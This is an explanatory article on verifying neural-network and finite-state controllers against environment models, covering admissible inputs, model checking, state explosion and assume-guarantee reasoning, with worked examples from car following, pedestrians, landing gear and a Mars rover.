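# Restricting environment models to admissible inputs when verifying learned controllers

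## What is verified, and what the environment model adds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers and software companies use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Researchers have since extended it to learned controllers, which are trained programs (today mostly neural networks) that read measurements and choose actions for a car, an aircraft or a robot. A proof about such a controller needs a formal description of the controller's surroundings. The engineer can leave out surroundings that nobody expects the controller to meet. A check that would otherwise fail or never finish can then succeed, but the proof covers only the surroundings that remain in the description.

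An alternative to proof is to drive the car and count accidents. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates that a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start over after a change to even one line of the planning software.

### System, environment and property

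*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system S, a model of the environment E, and a property Φ. It returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, an execution in which Φ fails.

When the system S contains a controller, it has two parts, the controller and the plant. The controller reads inputs and chooses actions. The plant is the physical thing under control, such as a car with its brakes and tyres, and equations or transition rules describe how it moves. The environment model E covers everything outside S that can affect it, such as other road users, wind, ice and sensor noise. E determines the admissible inputs, which are the input values and sequences of values over time that the proof must cover. The least restrictive choice of E, the most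 general environment, allows every input at every moment.

Φ is usually a safety property, which Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis gloss in *Turing Lecture* as "nothing bad happens", such as a car never touching the one in front. They contrast this with a liveness property, "something good happens", such as the car eventually arriving. When a safety property like this fails, it fails at a definite moment, so a finite record of events can refute it.

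Controller and plant have to go into the proof together. A braking command changes the car's speed, the speed changes the distance to the car ahead, and that distance is part of the controller's next input. The closed loop is the controller, plant and environment taken as one object, each affecting the next step of the others. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of it as

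x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, with ε in **E**.

Here x is the current state (positions, speeds and so on), F describes how the plant moves by itself, u(x) is the controller's output, the matrix B specifies which parts of the state that output drives, and δ is the length of the time step. At each step, the disturbance ε can take any value in the set **E** of admissible perturbations. Checking a network without F is much easier, but it can't show whether "brake gently" is the right output for a given input, because that depends on what the car does next.

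### Searching every state

Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis independently in France, founded model checking in the early 1980s as a way to verify systems by exhaustive search. The engineer represents the system as a finite graph. Each node is a state, such as one combination of gap, speed and brake setting, and each arrow is a step that the controller, plant and environment together permit. To check a safety property, the model checker starts from the initial states, follows every arrow and records each state it reaches. If it reaches a state that violates the property, the path to that state is a counterexample. If it finds no violation and no new states remain, the property holds because every reachable state has been checked.

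The state explosion problem makes verification difficult: a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. According to Emerson and colleagues, listing states one at a time may be adequate for systems with about a million states. Symbolic methods, which store a large set of states in one compact formula, raised that number past 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰ for some systems.

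The environment adds to the state count like any other component. The most general environment takes a lot of computation to check, because every state has an outgoing arrow for every conceivable input. If the car ahead can choose among ten braking levels ten times a second, it has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of choices over five seconds. Many of these lead to the same state, so a model checker does not go through them individually, but it still has to visit every state that any of them reaches.

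One remedy is to check a simpler model in place of the real system. The model is an over-approximation if it contains all the real system's behaviours and possibly others. A safety proof on an over-approximation also holds for the real system, because it covers everything the real system can do. A counterexample, however, may be spurious, meaning that it depends on one of the extra behaviours and the real system cannot produce it. Emerson and colleagues describe a loop in which the tool replays each counterexample on the real system. If the real system does not reproduce the violation, the tool uses the counterexample to make the model more precise and starts again.

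Environment models can also over-approximate, meaning that they include more behaviour than the real environment can produce. Seshia and colleagues write that this is usually acceptable for device drivers and similar targets. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect it to cause so many spurious reports that the check becomes useless in practice.

The remedy for a false alarm depends on its cause. If the model of the controller or the plant is too crude, a more precise calculation removes the alarm and requires only more computing time. If the environment model allows too many inputs, more calculation will not help, because the input that triggers the alarm is in the model. Somebody has to decide that this input cannot occur, or that the proof need not cover it, and remove it from the model.

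### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network controller is a long arithmetic formula, computed by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and an offset, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on recorded or simulated examples.

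Akinwande and colleagues use a standard test case, an adaptive cruise control network with five layers of 20 ReLU units and roughly 1,800 weights and offsets. Although it is tiny by current standards, nobody can read it. A reviewer of a hand-written controller can look for the line that compares the gap with a safe distance, and may find a comment there about the situations the programmer had in mind, but a list of 1,800 decimals has no such line. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list poor interpretability among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, along with poor performance in conditions unlike those of training. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a trained cruise-control network, with four layers of 64 units, that produced unsafe actions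 on some inputs and crashed as a result. Since the weights do not reveal the conditions for which a network is fit, those conditions have to be stated elsewhere, and in a proof they are stated in E.

Neural networks also change the search. The states are now real numbers, so no program can list them all. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives the cruise-control network up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off patterns, and the network follows a single linear formula only within one pattern. Verification tools therefore enclose whole regions of states at each step and check that the enclosures don't overlap the bad region. Because the enclosures are over-approximations, Akinwande and colleagues treat a failed check as inconclusive, not as proof that the system is unsafe. Their tool, CLIPPER, certified the cruise control in half a second. Four other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth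 gave an inconclusive result although the property holds.

The proof covers a narrow case. The car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, at about 32 m/s against 30 for the follower, and responds to a constant command to brake at 2 m/s². Throughout the five-second run, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. The lead car's braking is part of the environment, but it is modelled in the equations of motion, F, rather than in the perturbation set **E**, which contains only zero. Anyone judging such a proof should therefore check both F and **E** for restrictions on the environment.

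The plant model matters as much. *NNV* (2020), a paper on another verification tool, tests a cruise-control network of the same size with two models of the cars. The same weights work well with the linear model used in training but are significantly less safe with a nonlinear one.

### Two cars, worked through

The next example is small enough to do by hand. Its numbers are an illustration, and the arithmetic is original to it.

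Two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 metres apart. When the lead car brakes, the following car carries on at full speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stands still. It covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres before braking and 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the lead car brakes at b m/s², it stops in 30² / (2b) = 450/b metres. For b of at least 6 the lead car is the slower of the two from the moment it brakes until both have stopped. The gap therefore shrinks all the way, and the place to look for a collision is at the end. The starting gap needed is

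90 − 450/b metres.

| Lead car's braking b | Lead car stops in | Gap needed | Result from a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 15 m | 25 m to spare |
| 9 m/s² | 50 m | 40 m | stops just as the gap closes |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 45 m | collision at about 7.7 m/s |
| stops dead | 0 m | 90 m | collision at about 24.5 m/s |

With 40 metres available, the condition is 90 − 450/b ≤ 40, which gives b ≤ 9 if we count the cars just touching at rest as safe. Braking below 6 m/s² only leaves the lead car further ahead. So the controller is safe exactly when b is at most 9, and the admissible-input restriction is that the lead car never brakes harder than 9 m/s².

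The bound also holds when the lead car's braking varies. Once the following car has begun to respond, its behavior does not depend on what the lead car does next. A lead car that brakes at 4, then 9, then 2 m/s² is always at least as far along the road as one that brakes at 9 m/s² from the start, so one calculation covers infinitely many input sequences. Neural network controllers rarely allow this shortcut, because their response can change with every small change in input, and the hardest braking may not be the worst case.

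The formula is a special case of the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the full formula, which also allows for the follower speeding up during its reaction time. With that acceleration set to zero and the numbers above, it reduces to 90 − 450/b.

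Without the restriction, the most general environment lets the lead car stop instantly, and the controller fails. With only this one input, the controller could pass by keeping 90 metres behind, but that gap is more than twice as long. With more inputs, no such fix exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and illustrate the problem with a car surrounded by others. No action by that car can guarantee that its neighbours won't drive into it. A verifier with the most general environment would therefore reject every controller for that car and could not help anyone choose between good and bad ones.

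The example can also produce a false alarm of the other kind. If the engineer does not know the exact reaction time and cautiously sets it to 0.7 seconds in the model, the modelled stopping distance rises to 96 metres. The check then returns a spurious counterexample, a collision at b = 9 that the real car would avoid because its reaction time is 0.5 seconds. Measuring the reaction time more accurately removes the counterexample without changing the environment model. Lowering the bound on b to 8 would also remove it, but the proof would then cover fewer cases to compensate for a poor measurement.

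### What a restriction buys and what it costs

Tightening the environment model only removes behaviours, so it can never make a safe closed loop unsafe. It can remove false alarms, which is the usual reason for doing it. If lead cars on the road in question never brake harder than 8 m/s², every counterexample with b above 9 is spurious, and bounding b at 9 removes them all while still covering all the braking that occurs. The model then allows fewer behaviours than the most general environment and more than the real one, as it should. Tightening the model too far makes the property trivial. For example, if the lead car may not brake at all, almost any following controller passes.

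Restricting the inputs also reduces the search, which can be reason enough to do it. In a finite model, fewer inputs mean fewer transitions and often fewer reachable states, although a rule that refers to the past ("at most one emergency stop a minute") adds some states back, because the model has to record when the last stop was. For neural networks the reduction can be large. In another of their test cases, Akinwande and colleagues verify a vehicle whose controller has 500 ReLU units. The starting positions lie in a square 0.05 units wide, and the only disturbance is a tiny one to the speed. In the first pass, these limits determined whether 493 of the units were on or off, leaving only 7 undecided. A wider starting region or a larger disturbance could have left more units undecided, but not fewer.

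However, the proof gives no information about the inputs it leaves out. The two cars collide at under 8 m/s when b = 10 and at more than 24 m/s when the lead car stops instantly, but the proof for b ≤ 9 is valid either way and doesn't cover either case. Excluded inputs can also occur in practice. If the lead car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than its brakes could manage, and the following car hits it despite a correct proof of safety for braking up to 9 m/s².

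## Writing the admissible inputs as an environment model for a model checker

In the two-car example, a single number, the limit on the lead car's braking, determined the admissible inputs. Many restrictions also concern the order in which inputs arrive. For a finite-state controller, the engineer writes these restrictions as a finite automaton whose outputs are the controller's inputs. The admissible sequences are those the automaton can emit, and the model checker searches the automaton and the controller together.

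### Composing an environment with a controller

*Environment Modeling and Language Universality* (Raimi, Hojati and Namjoshi, 2000) defines such machines for digital circuits. A machine has a finite set of states, one or more initial states, and input and output variables that are each 0 or 1. A transition (s, i, o, t) means that in state s, on reading i, the machine can emit o and move to state t. Several transitions may share the same s and i. In an environment model, the engineer uses them to leave events open, such as whether a driver touches a lever at a given moment.

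Composing an environment E with a controller M gives a machine whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is a state of E and u a state of M. It has a step from (s, u) to (t, v) when both of these hold for the same values o and i:

- E can move from s to t while reading i and emitting o.
- M can move from u to v while reading o and emitting i.

For example, the lever for a car's turn indicators has three positions and can't move between left and right without passing through neutral. The environment automaton has one state per position, and at each step it emits the position it moves to. From neutral it can move to any position, but from left or right it can only stay or return to neutral. The controller sets the lights to match the lever. The property to check is that the lights never switch directly from flashing on one side to flashing on the other.

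| Current pair (lever, lights) | Positions the lever can emit | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (neutral, off) | left, neutral, right | (left, flashing left), (neutral, off), (right, flashing right) |
| (left, flashing left) | left, neutral | (left, flashing left), (neutral, off) |
| (right, flashing right) | right, neutral | (right, flashing right), (neutral, off) |

The search starts at (neutral, off) and reaches three of the nine pairs, with seven transitions between them. None of these transitions switches sides directly, so the property holds. The most general environment is an automaton with a single state and a loop for each position. Composing it with the same controller gives three states and nine transitions, two of which violate the property. The restriction removes those two transitions without changing the number of states.

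Sometimes the one-state automaton is an exact model of the surroundings. Raimi and colleagues work out when an engineer can replace a neighbouring circuit with free inputs without changing what the rest of the network can do. The replacement is exact if the circuit can produce every possible output sequence, whatever it receives from its neighbours. The lever does not meet this condition because it can never produce left immediately followed by right.

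Composition can also produce a model that can't take a step. Raimi and colleagues describe one machine that copies its input to its output and another that inverts it. Each works on its own, but when each reads the other's output, no pair of values satisfies both, so the composition has no step out of its initial state. A safety check then passes only because the model never moves, which is called a vacuous proof. The lever automaton can't cause this, since it doesn't read the lights and the controller accepts every lever position.

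### Ten sensors

How a restriction affects the size of the search depends on what it forbids. Suppose a controller has ten binary sensors and the model stores their current readings as part of the state. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of readings, or valuations. With no restriction, any valuation can follow itself or any other, which gives 1,024² = 1,048,576 possible transitions between valuations.

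If at most one sensor changes per step, each valuation has 11 successors, one for each sensor that might change and one for no change, so 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 transitions remain. Every valuation is still reachable. If at most one sensor is ever on, only 11 valuations remain, one with all sensors off and ten with exactly one on.

| Restriction | Valuations | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
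| At most one sensor changes per step | 1,024 | 11,264 |
| At most one sensor is on | 11 | 121 |
| Both | 11 | 31 |

The one-change rule removes almost 99% of the transitions but keeps every valuation. It can still make a property provable because some combinations of valuation and controller state may become unreachable. Going from all sensors off to all on, for example, takes at least ten steps with the rule instead of one, so the controller has time to respond in between.

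Restricting the inputs can also increase the number of reachable states, because the automaton may need memory to enforce the restriction. For example, a model might require that all sensors start off, that at most one changes per step, and that there are at most 20 changes in total. This admits fewer sequences than the one-change rule alone, but the automaton has to count the changes, so the same readings with different counts are different states. The number of reachable states rises from 1,024 to 8,448.

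The modelling style determines whether the one-change rule itself needs extra memory. In the formalism of Raimi and colleagues, readings are labels on transitions. The unrestricted environment then has one state with 1,024 loops, and the rule that at most one sensor is on has one state with 11 loops. The one-change rule needs 1,024 states, because the automaton must store the last valuation to determine which 11 can follow. Composing it with a 50-state controller could produce up to 51,200 states, compared with at most 50 for the unrestricted environment.

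### Writing larger environments as scenarios

Few engineers could draw the automaton for an aircraft's surroundings state by state. Dhaussy, Roger and Boniol, in *Reducing State Explosion with Context Modeling for Model-Checking*, present the Context Description Language (CDL), in which the engineer writes short scenarios and combines them. A context C has the grammar

C ::= M | C₁ ; C₂ | C₁ + C₂ | C₁ ‖ C₂

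M ::= 0 | a! ; M | a? ; M.

Here a! means that the environment sends message a, a? means that it waits for a, and 0 marks the end. A semicolon runs two contexts in sequence, + runs one of the two, and ‖ runs both in parallel, with their events interleaved in any order.

The main case is the controller of an anti-aircraft system, whose environment consists of devices that log in to it. Each device waits for a start message, sends a login request and receives either an acceptance or a refusal. An accepted device requests an operation and eventually logs out. Three such devices running in parallel make up a context.

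Messages travel through queues, one for the controller and one for the context, so a message can take effect several steps after it is sent. If the context does not expect the first message in its queue, the composition rules discard that message. An engineer who wants to catch unexpected messages from the controller therefore has to write a property about them.

CDL does not allow endless loops, so every context unfolds into a finite graph without cycles. If the model checker runs out of memory, the accompanying tool, OBP, splits this graph at a branching point into sub-contexts and checks each with the whole controller. It splits any sub-context that is still too large again. Dhaussy and colleagues measured the effect of this splitting on a computer with 3 GB of memory.

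| Devices | States, context unsplit | Sub-contexts | States, all sub-contexts added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 269,977 | 3 | 270,095 |
| 4 | 939,689 | 3 | 939,807 |
| 5 | out of memory | 3 | 2,616,502 |
| 7 | out of memory | 55 | 64,746,500 |

Splitting the context reduces the number of states held in memory at once, but not the total, which rises by 118 with four devices. With seven devices, each run explores about 1.2 million states on average, not far above the largest case that fitted in memory without splitting. The sub-contexts together contain every behaviour of the original context, so splitting does not change the coverage of the proof, which the engineer has already limited by choosing what to put into the context.

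In a larger test, Teodorov, Dhaussy and Le Roux (2015), in *Environment-driven reachability for timed systems*, modelled the environment of an aircraft landing gear as a pilot who moves the gear handle and a source of faults that injects one, two or three permanent failures from a list of 18. After they removed impossible combinations, such as a valve stuck both open and closed, 885 failure contexts remained. They analysed 163 of these and explored over 2.2 billion states, but some two-failure cases ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB.

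With one failure and three handle movements, 16 of the 18 contexts fitted into 64 GB. The other two fitted after OBP split each into four parts. The parts overlapped, so the tool explored 1.06 and 1.15 times as many states as an unsplit run on the larger machine, and took 1.30 and 1.44 times as long. A second technique relies on the context having no cycles. Once the context has moved past an event, it never returns to it, so the tool can delete the states that belong to that stage. In the two-failure cases this freed about 49% of the states on average. However, the tool can then no longer trace a violation back to the start unless it writes the deleted states to disk.

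The environment model allows at most three handle movements. This limit makes it possible to check two of the one-failure cases that ran out of memory, even at 128 GB, when the number of movements was unlimited. But a check that stops after three movements misses anything that first becomes possible later. In the model without failures, 44,331 system states are possible after the third movement and 87,780 after the sixth, when the numbers settle into a repeating pattern.

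A higher limit on handle movements causes the same memory effect as in the ten-sensor example. Without failures, the model has 352,379 states with a one-state pilot who can move the handle forever. With a pilot who stops after 1,000 movements, it has 87,540,904 states, about 248 times as many, although this pilot can do less.

Teodorov and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a complete description of the environment. They defend this assumption by arguing that nobody can develop software correctly without knowing the constraints on its use. But Dhaussy and colleagues report that design documents in industry often described the environment incompletely, and that they had to interview the engineers to recover what the documents left implicit. For a learned controller, the engineer may not have such a document, because the training data take the place of a written account of the conditions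 of use.

### When a proof carries over to the real environment

A safety proof on an over-approximation carries over to the real system, so the environment model must be able to produce every input sequence that the real environment can. This requirement does not depend on how the controller computes its actions, so it applies to neural networks as well as finite-state machines.

*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) applies the same rule to systems whose steps have probabilities. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) notes that the rule also covers more general properties, provided they are claims about all paths. Claims that some path exists do not carry over from the model to the real system. For example, a traffic model might include gaps between cars that never occur on the real road, so a proof that the car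 can always find a gap in the model would not show that it can do so on the road.

An environment model can easily omit a real input sequence, as the lever automaton does. The lever always passes through neutral, so the automaton rules out a left reading followed directly by a right one. But if the controller reads the lever's position every 100 milliseconds and the driver flicks it across in 60, the controller can miss neutral and read left and then right. The proof does not cover this case.

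An environment model can also be too loose in one respect and too tight in another, so a counterexample may be spurious and a proof may not cover all real behaviour.

### Widening and narrowing a model of a pedestrian

An engineer who writes a model from typical cases tends to leave out unusual ones. Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose starting from such typical models and widening them mechanically. They use timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. Each event has a window between an earliest and a latest time. Three rules widen a model, and Chen and Jiang prove for each that the new model keeps every observable behaviour of the old one:

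- Extend the window of an event.
- Merge two models that differ only in their windows, taking the earlier start and the later end.
- Remove a signal that one part of the environment waits for, if the controller cannot observe that signal.

Applying these rules repeatedly produces a tree, with the experts' models as leaves and the most permissive model at the root. The model checker starts at the root. If the controller passes there, it is safe in every environment in the tree. If it fails, the checker moves down to narrower models and returns the narrowest ones in which the controller still fails. These models are easier for experts to interpret because they resemble situations the experts described.

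The case study is a car at a junction with traffic lights and one pedestrian. The property to verify is that the car and the pedestrian never cross at the same time. One leaf models a law-abiding pedestrian who starts on green and takes 1 to 4 seconds to cross, and the other models a pedestrian who may cross on red. The car's controller is deliberately faulty and drives whenever its light is green, ignoring the pedestrian.

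This controller passes the check against the law-abiding pedestrian, so an engineer who had written only that model would have a correct proof for a controller that never checks whether the road is clear. It fails against the pedestrian who crosses on red, as expected. It also fails against a widened version of the law-abiding pedestrian, who still starts on green but takes up to 10 seconds to cross, because the car sets off when the lights change while the pedestrian is still in the road. Nobody had described a slow pedestrian, and the checker found this case only because the first rule had extended the time window. Chen and Jiang then subtract the original model from the widened one, which isolates the slow crossing as the cause.

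Chen and Jiang describe a pass at the root model as safety under all possible environment conditions. That holds only if the root model admits every behavior the real environment can produce. In the case study, the root model's window for crossing ends at 15 seconds, and they note that extending it further would increase coverage. The method also requires the starting models to have the same structure and differ only in their parameters, so it could not add a second pedestrian or a cyclist by itself.

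The approach grew out of work on pacemakers. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices With Model Abstraction and Refinement*, researchers widened a heart model and refined it by hand whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) replaced the manual work with a tree whose root covers all possible inputs to the pacemaker. Covering every input is feasible for a device that receives a few kinds of electrical event, but a controller that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs, most of which don't resemble anything seen on a road.

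### Using counterexamples to tighten the model

Engineers often discover that a restriction is missing when a check fails. If the violation persists with a more precise model of the controller and plant, they examine the inputs that led to it. If the environment can produce those inputs, the controller needs repair. Otherwise, they add a restriction that rules out those inputs and run the check again.

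If the engineer excludes only the sequence in a counterexample, the checker will usually return a nearly identical one. The engineer therefore has to find a general rule, which may exclude too much. Suppose a counterexample in the ten-sensor system has sensors 3 and 7 changing in the same step, which the engineer knows can't happen. A rule against that combination removes 262,144 of the 1,048,576 possible changes. A rule that at most one sensor changes per step also eliminates the counterexample, but it removes 1,037,312 changes. If sensors 2 and 5 share a fuse, the broader rule wrongly excludes the case where the fuse blows and both switch off at once.

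When a check fails, an engineer may be tempted to remove the input that caused it, because this always makes that particular failure disappear. For the slow pedestrian, the engineer could make the car wait until the road is clear, or add the assumption that pedestrians cross within four seconds. Either change removes the counterexample, but with the second the car still drives at anyone who needs longer, such as a pedestrian walking at 0.8 m/s, who takes 10 seconds to cross an 8-metre road.

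Repeating the second response after every failure would eventually produce a set of inputs on which the controller is safe. That set describes what the controller can handle and gives no evidence about pedestrians. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) proposes software that infers the missing conditions automatically, but someone still has to establish that the real environment meets them.

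A sound reason for excluding an input from the environment model can be stated without mentioning the controller or the failed proof. For example, an input can be excluded because the lever has to pass through neutral, which an engineer can test on the lever at the controller's sampling rate. If the check fails when pedestrians take more than four seconds to cross, that is a reason to change the controller or keep the car away from places where people cross slowly, not a reason to exclude slow pedestrians from the model.

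## Splitting the proof with assumptions and guarantees

Every environment model is an assumption about the controller's surroundings, and someone has to establish that it holds. If part of the surroundings is another component that the engineer has a model of, such as the program that passes sensor readings to the controller, the engineer can prove the assumption about that component separately. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, also makes large systems easier to check, because no single check has to include every component in full.

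### The triple and the basic rule

The basic statement is a triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, with an assumption A, a component M and a property P. It is true if P holds in every system that contains M and satisfies A. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, give the simplest rule for a system of two components:

- If ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ (M1 satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A)
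- and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ (M2 satisfies A whatever its own surroundings do),
- then ⟨true⟩ M1 ‖ M2 ⟨P⟩ (the two together satisfy P).

In the two-car example, M1 is the following car, M2 is the lead car, A is "the lead car never brakes harder than 9 m/s²" and P is "the cars never collide". The stopping-distance calculation proved ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. The claim ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ is about the lead car's brakes and tyres and the road, and needs separate evidence.

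To see why the rule is sound, take any run of the two components together. M2's part of the run is something M2 can do, so it satisfies A. M1 has therefore acted in an environment that satisfies A, so the run satisfies P. This holds for every run, so P holds for the whole system.

Using A as a small substitute for M2 reduces the number of states to check. If M1 and M2 have 1,000 states each, the two together can have a million. If A has 10 states, the check on M1 and the check on M2 each cover at most about 10,000, not counting the states of P. This works only if A rules out enough behavior for M1 to satisfy P while still allowing everything M2 does.

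Without the check on M2, the engineer has only a conditional result, which doesn't cover a lead car that runs into a lorry. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) warn against treating an assumption as a constraint on the environment. A specification can assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but the program can't prevent the user from doing so.

Engineers often write the assumption and the guarantee as a pair (A, G), called a contract. Under the definitions in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a component implements the contract if its behaviour satisfies A ⇒ G (G holds whenever A does), and an environment is valid for the contract if it satisfies A.

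### Computing the weakest assumption

An engineer can compute A from M1 and P instead of guessing it. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) does this for finite-state components. In its example, a component called Writer updates a variable that its environment can also update. Writer acquires a mutex (a lock that only one party can hold at a time), enters its critical section, updates the variable, exits the section and releases the lock. The environment can also acquire and release the lock and enter and exit its own critical section, but the model doesn't require it to acquire the lock before entering. P requires that Writer and the environment are never in their critical sections at the same time.

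The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Compose with the error automaton.** The tool adds an error state to the automaton for P and sends every forbidden action there. It composes the result with Writer and the lock, so that every path to the error state is a violation.
2. **Hide internal actions.** Writer's own actions become unlabelled steps, because the environment can't control them. The tool then merges states that behave alike from the outside, which leaves four states and the error state.
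3. **Propagate the error backwards.** If unlabelled steps lead from a state to the error, no environment can prevent the violation from there, so the tool turns that state into an error too. In the example, this happens to the state in which the environment has entered without the lock, because Writer can acquire the lock and enter at any moment. The tool also discards states from which no path leads to the error.
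4. **Determinise.** One action may lead from the same state to several others. The tool groups these into a single state and treats the group as an error if any member is one. The mutex example needs no grouping after step 3.
5. **Complete with a sink state.** Some actions have no transition because the component never takes part in them, such as releasing a lock that the environment doesn't hold. The tool directs these actions to a new state that allows everything from then on.
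6. **Remove the error state.** The tool deletes it along with every transition into it, and the remaining automaton is the assumption.

For the mutex, the resulting assumption has four states:

| Environment's situation | Acquire | Release | Enter | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lock | now holds the lock | sink | forbidden | forbidden |
| Holds the lock, outside the section | sink | now without the lock | now inside | forbidden |
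| Holds the lock, inside the section | sink | forbidden | forbidden | now outside |
| Sink | sink | sink | sink | sink |

The environment must hold the lock while it is in its critical section. The sink entries prevent the assumption from forbidding things that can't happen anyway.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that an environment satisfies this assumption exactly when the environment and the component together satisfy P, so the assumption is the weakest one possible. If an environment satisfied the assumption and a violation still occurred, its actions in that run would form a sequence that the algorithm had marked as an error, which the assumption forbids. Conversely, for every sequence that the assumption forbids, the component has a run with the same environment actions that leads to the error, so an environment that can produce the sequence can take part in a violation.

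The algorithm returns one of three verdicts. If the composition in step 1 can't reach the error state, P holds in every environment. If step 3 turns the initial state into an error state, P fails in every environment, because the component can violate it alone. Otherwise P holds in some environments, and the algorithm returns the assumption that describes them. An ordinary check with the most general environment would report a violation in the last two cases, so the engineer would not know whether to repair the component or restrict its environment.

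Giannakopoulou and colleagues also describe the assumption as the solution to a game in which the component tries to reach the error state and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption contains every winning strategy for the environment. The environment cannot observe the component's internal steps, so step 4 counts an action as losing if it might lead to the error.

Some winning strategies are useless in practice. For example, an environment that acquires the lock and never releases it keeps Writer out of its critical section forever, so P holds. Giannakopoulou and colleagues therefore suggest examining how the component behaves under its weakest assumption. If the component can do nothing useful under that assumption, its design is probably at fault.

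They tested the method on software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. They analyzed ExecCondChecker, a component that monitors conditions that must hold while the rover carries out a plan. It shares a variable with the Executive, the component that coordinates the plan. One property rules out conflicting accesses to this variable. The other requires that after the Executive reads the variable, ExecCondChecker does not read it until the Executive clears it.

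| Property | States after composition | After merging | After error propagation | Final assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicting access | 426 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| No read before clearing | 524 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

For conflicting accesses, the researchers expected an assumption that the environment must always hold the lock when it uses the variable. The tool produced a weaker assumption, which doesn't restrict what happens after the environment writes one value and then reads another while holding the lock. That sequence is impossible because nobody else can change the variable during that time.

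For the other property, the assumption requires the Executive to acquire the lock before reading and hold it until after clearing the variable. The design-level model of the Executive met this requirement, which completed the proof for the model. The researchers had translated that model by hand from the developers' flowcharts, so the result doesn't cover mistakes in the code.

Step 4 determines the algorithm's worst-case complexity, because the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the rover study, error propagation had already removed most of the ambiguity, so the number of groups stayed small. A component can also have far more states on its own than in its real surroundings, and if memory runs out, the algorithm returns no assumption.

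### Learning an assumption from queries and counterexamples

Cobleigh and colleagues avoid this by starting with a rough assumption and improving it. They use L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown finite automaton by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. Here the model checker answers it by running the sequence on M1 and looking for a violation of P. A conjecture proposes a complete automaton Aᵢ, and the model checker tests it in three steps:

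- It checks ⟨Aᵢ⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If this fails, Aᵢ allows too much, and L* uses the counterexample to strengthen it.
- If M1 passes, the tool checks ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨Aᵢ⟩. If M2 passes too, the proof is complete.
- If M2 fails, the tool replays M2's counterexample on M1. If M1 then violates P, the whole system has a real fault. If M1 does not, Aᵢ forbids harmless behaviour, and L* weakens it.

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a data channel. A component called Input receives an item, sends it to a component called Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output delivers the item and acknowledges it. P requires inputs and deliveries to alternate, starting with an input.

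L* first generates an assumption that allows sending and acknowledging at any time but forbids all deliveries. Input fails under this assumption because the environment can acknowledge an item without delivering it, and then a second input arrives too early. The next assumption forbids an acknowledgement directly after a send and allows a delivery there instead. Input passes under it and Output satisfies it, so this two-state assumption completes the proof.

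If Output can accept several sends before delivering, it no longer satisfies that assumption. The counterexample is send, send, deliver. Input always waits for an acknowledgement between sends, so it can't take part in this sequence, and the replay finds no violation. L* weakens the candidate assumption twice more, reaches the weakest assumption and completes the proof.

The process always ends because L* eventually reaches the weakest assumption, though it often finishes before then. If that assumption has n states (counting the error state), L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. The number of membership queries grows in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of different actions at the interface and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Splitting the proof therefore takes few queries when the components exchange few kinds of message through a simple protocol. A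 controller with ten binary sensors has k = 1,024 if each combination of readings counts as one action. Real-valued inputs make k infinite, so an engineer would first have to divide them into a finite number of classes.

On the rover, the largest check during learning covered 464 states, against 3,630 for checking both components together. However, learning took 8.6 seconds and the direct check took 0.5. The method therefore saves memory but takes longer, and the direct check was the better choice on a system this small.

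The learning algorithm also found that the rover violates the property. This property is worded almost the same as the "no read before clearing" property for which the 2002 study reported a satisfied assumption. Cobleigh and colleagues do not discuss the difference in results, which could come from a change in the model of the Executive or in the formal property.

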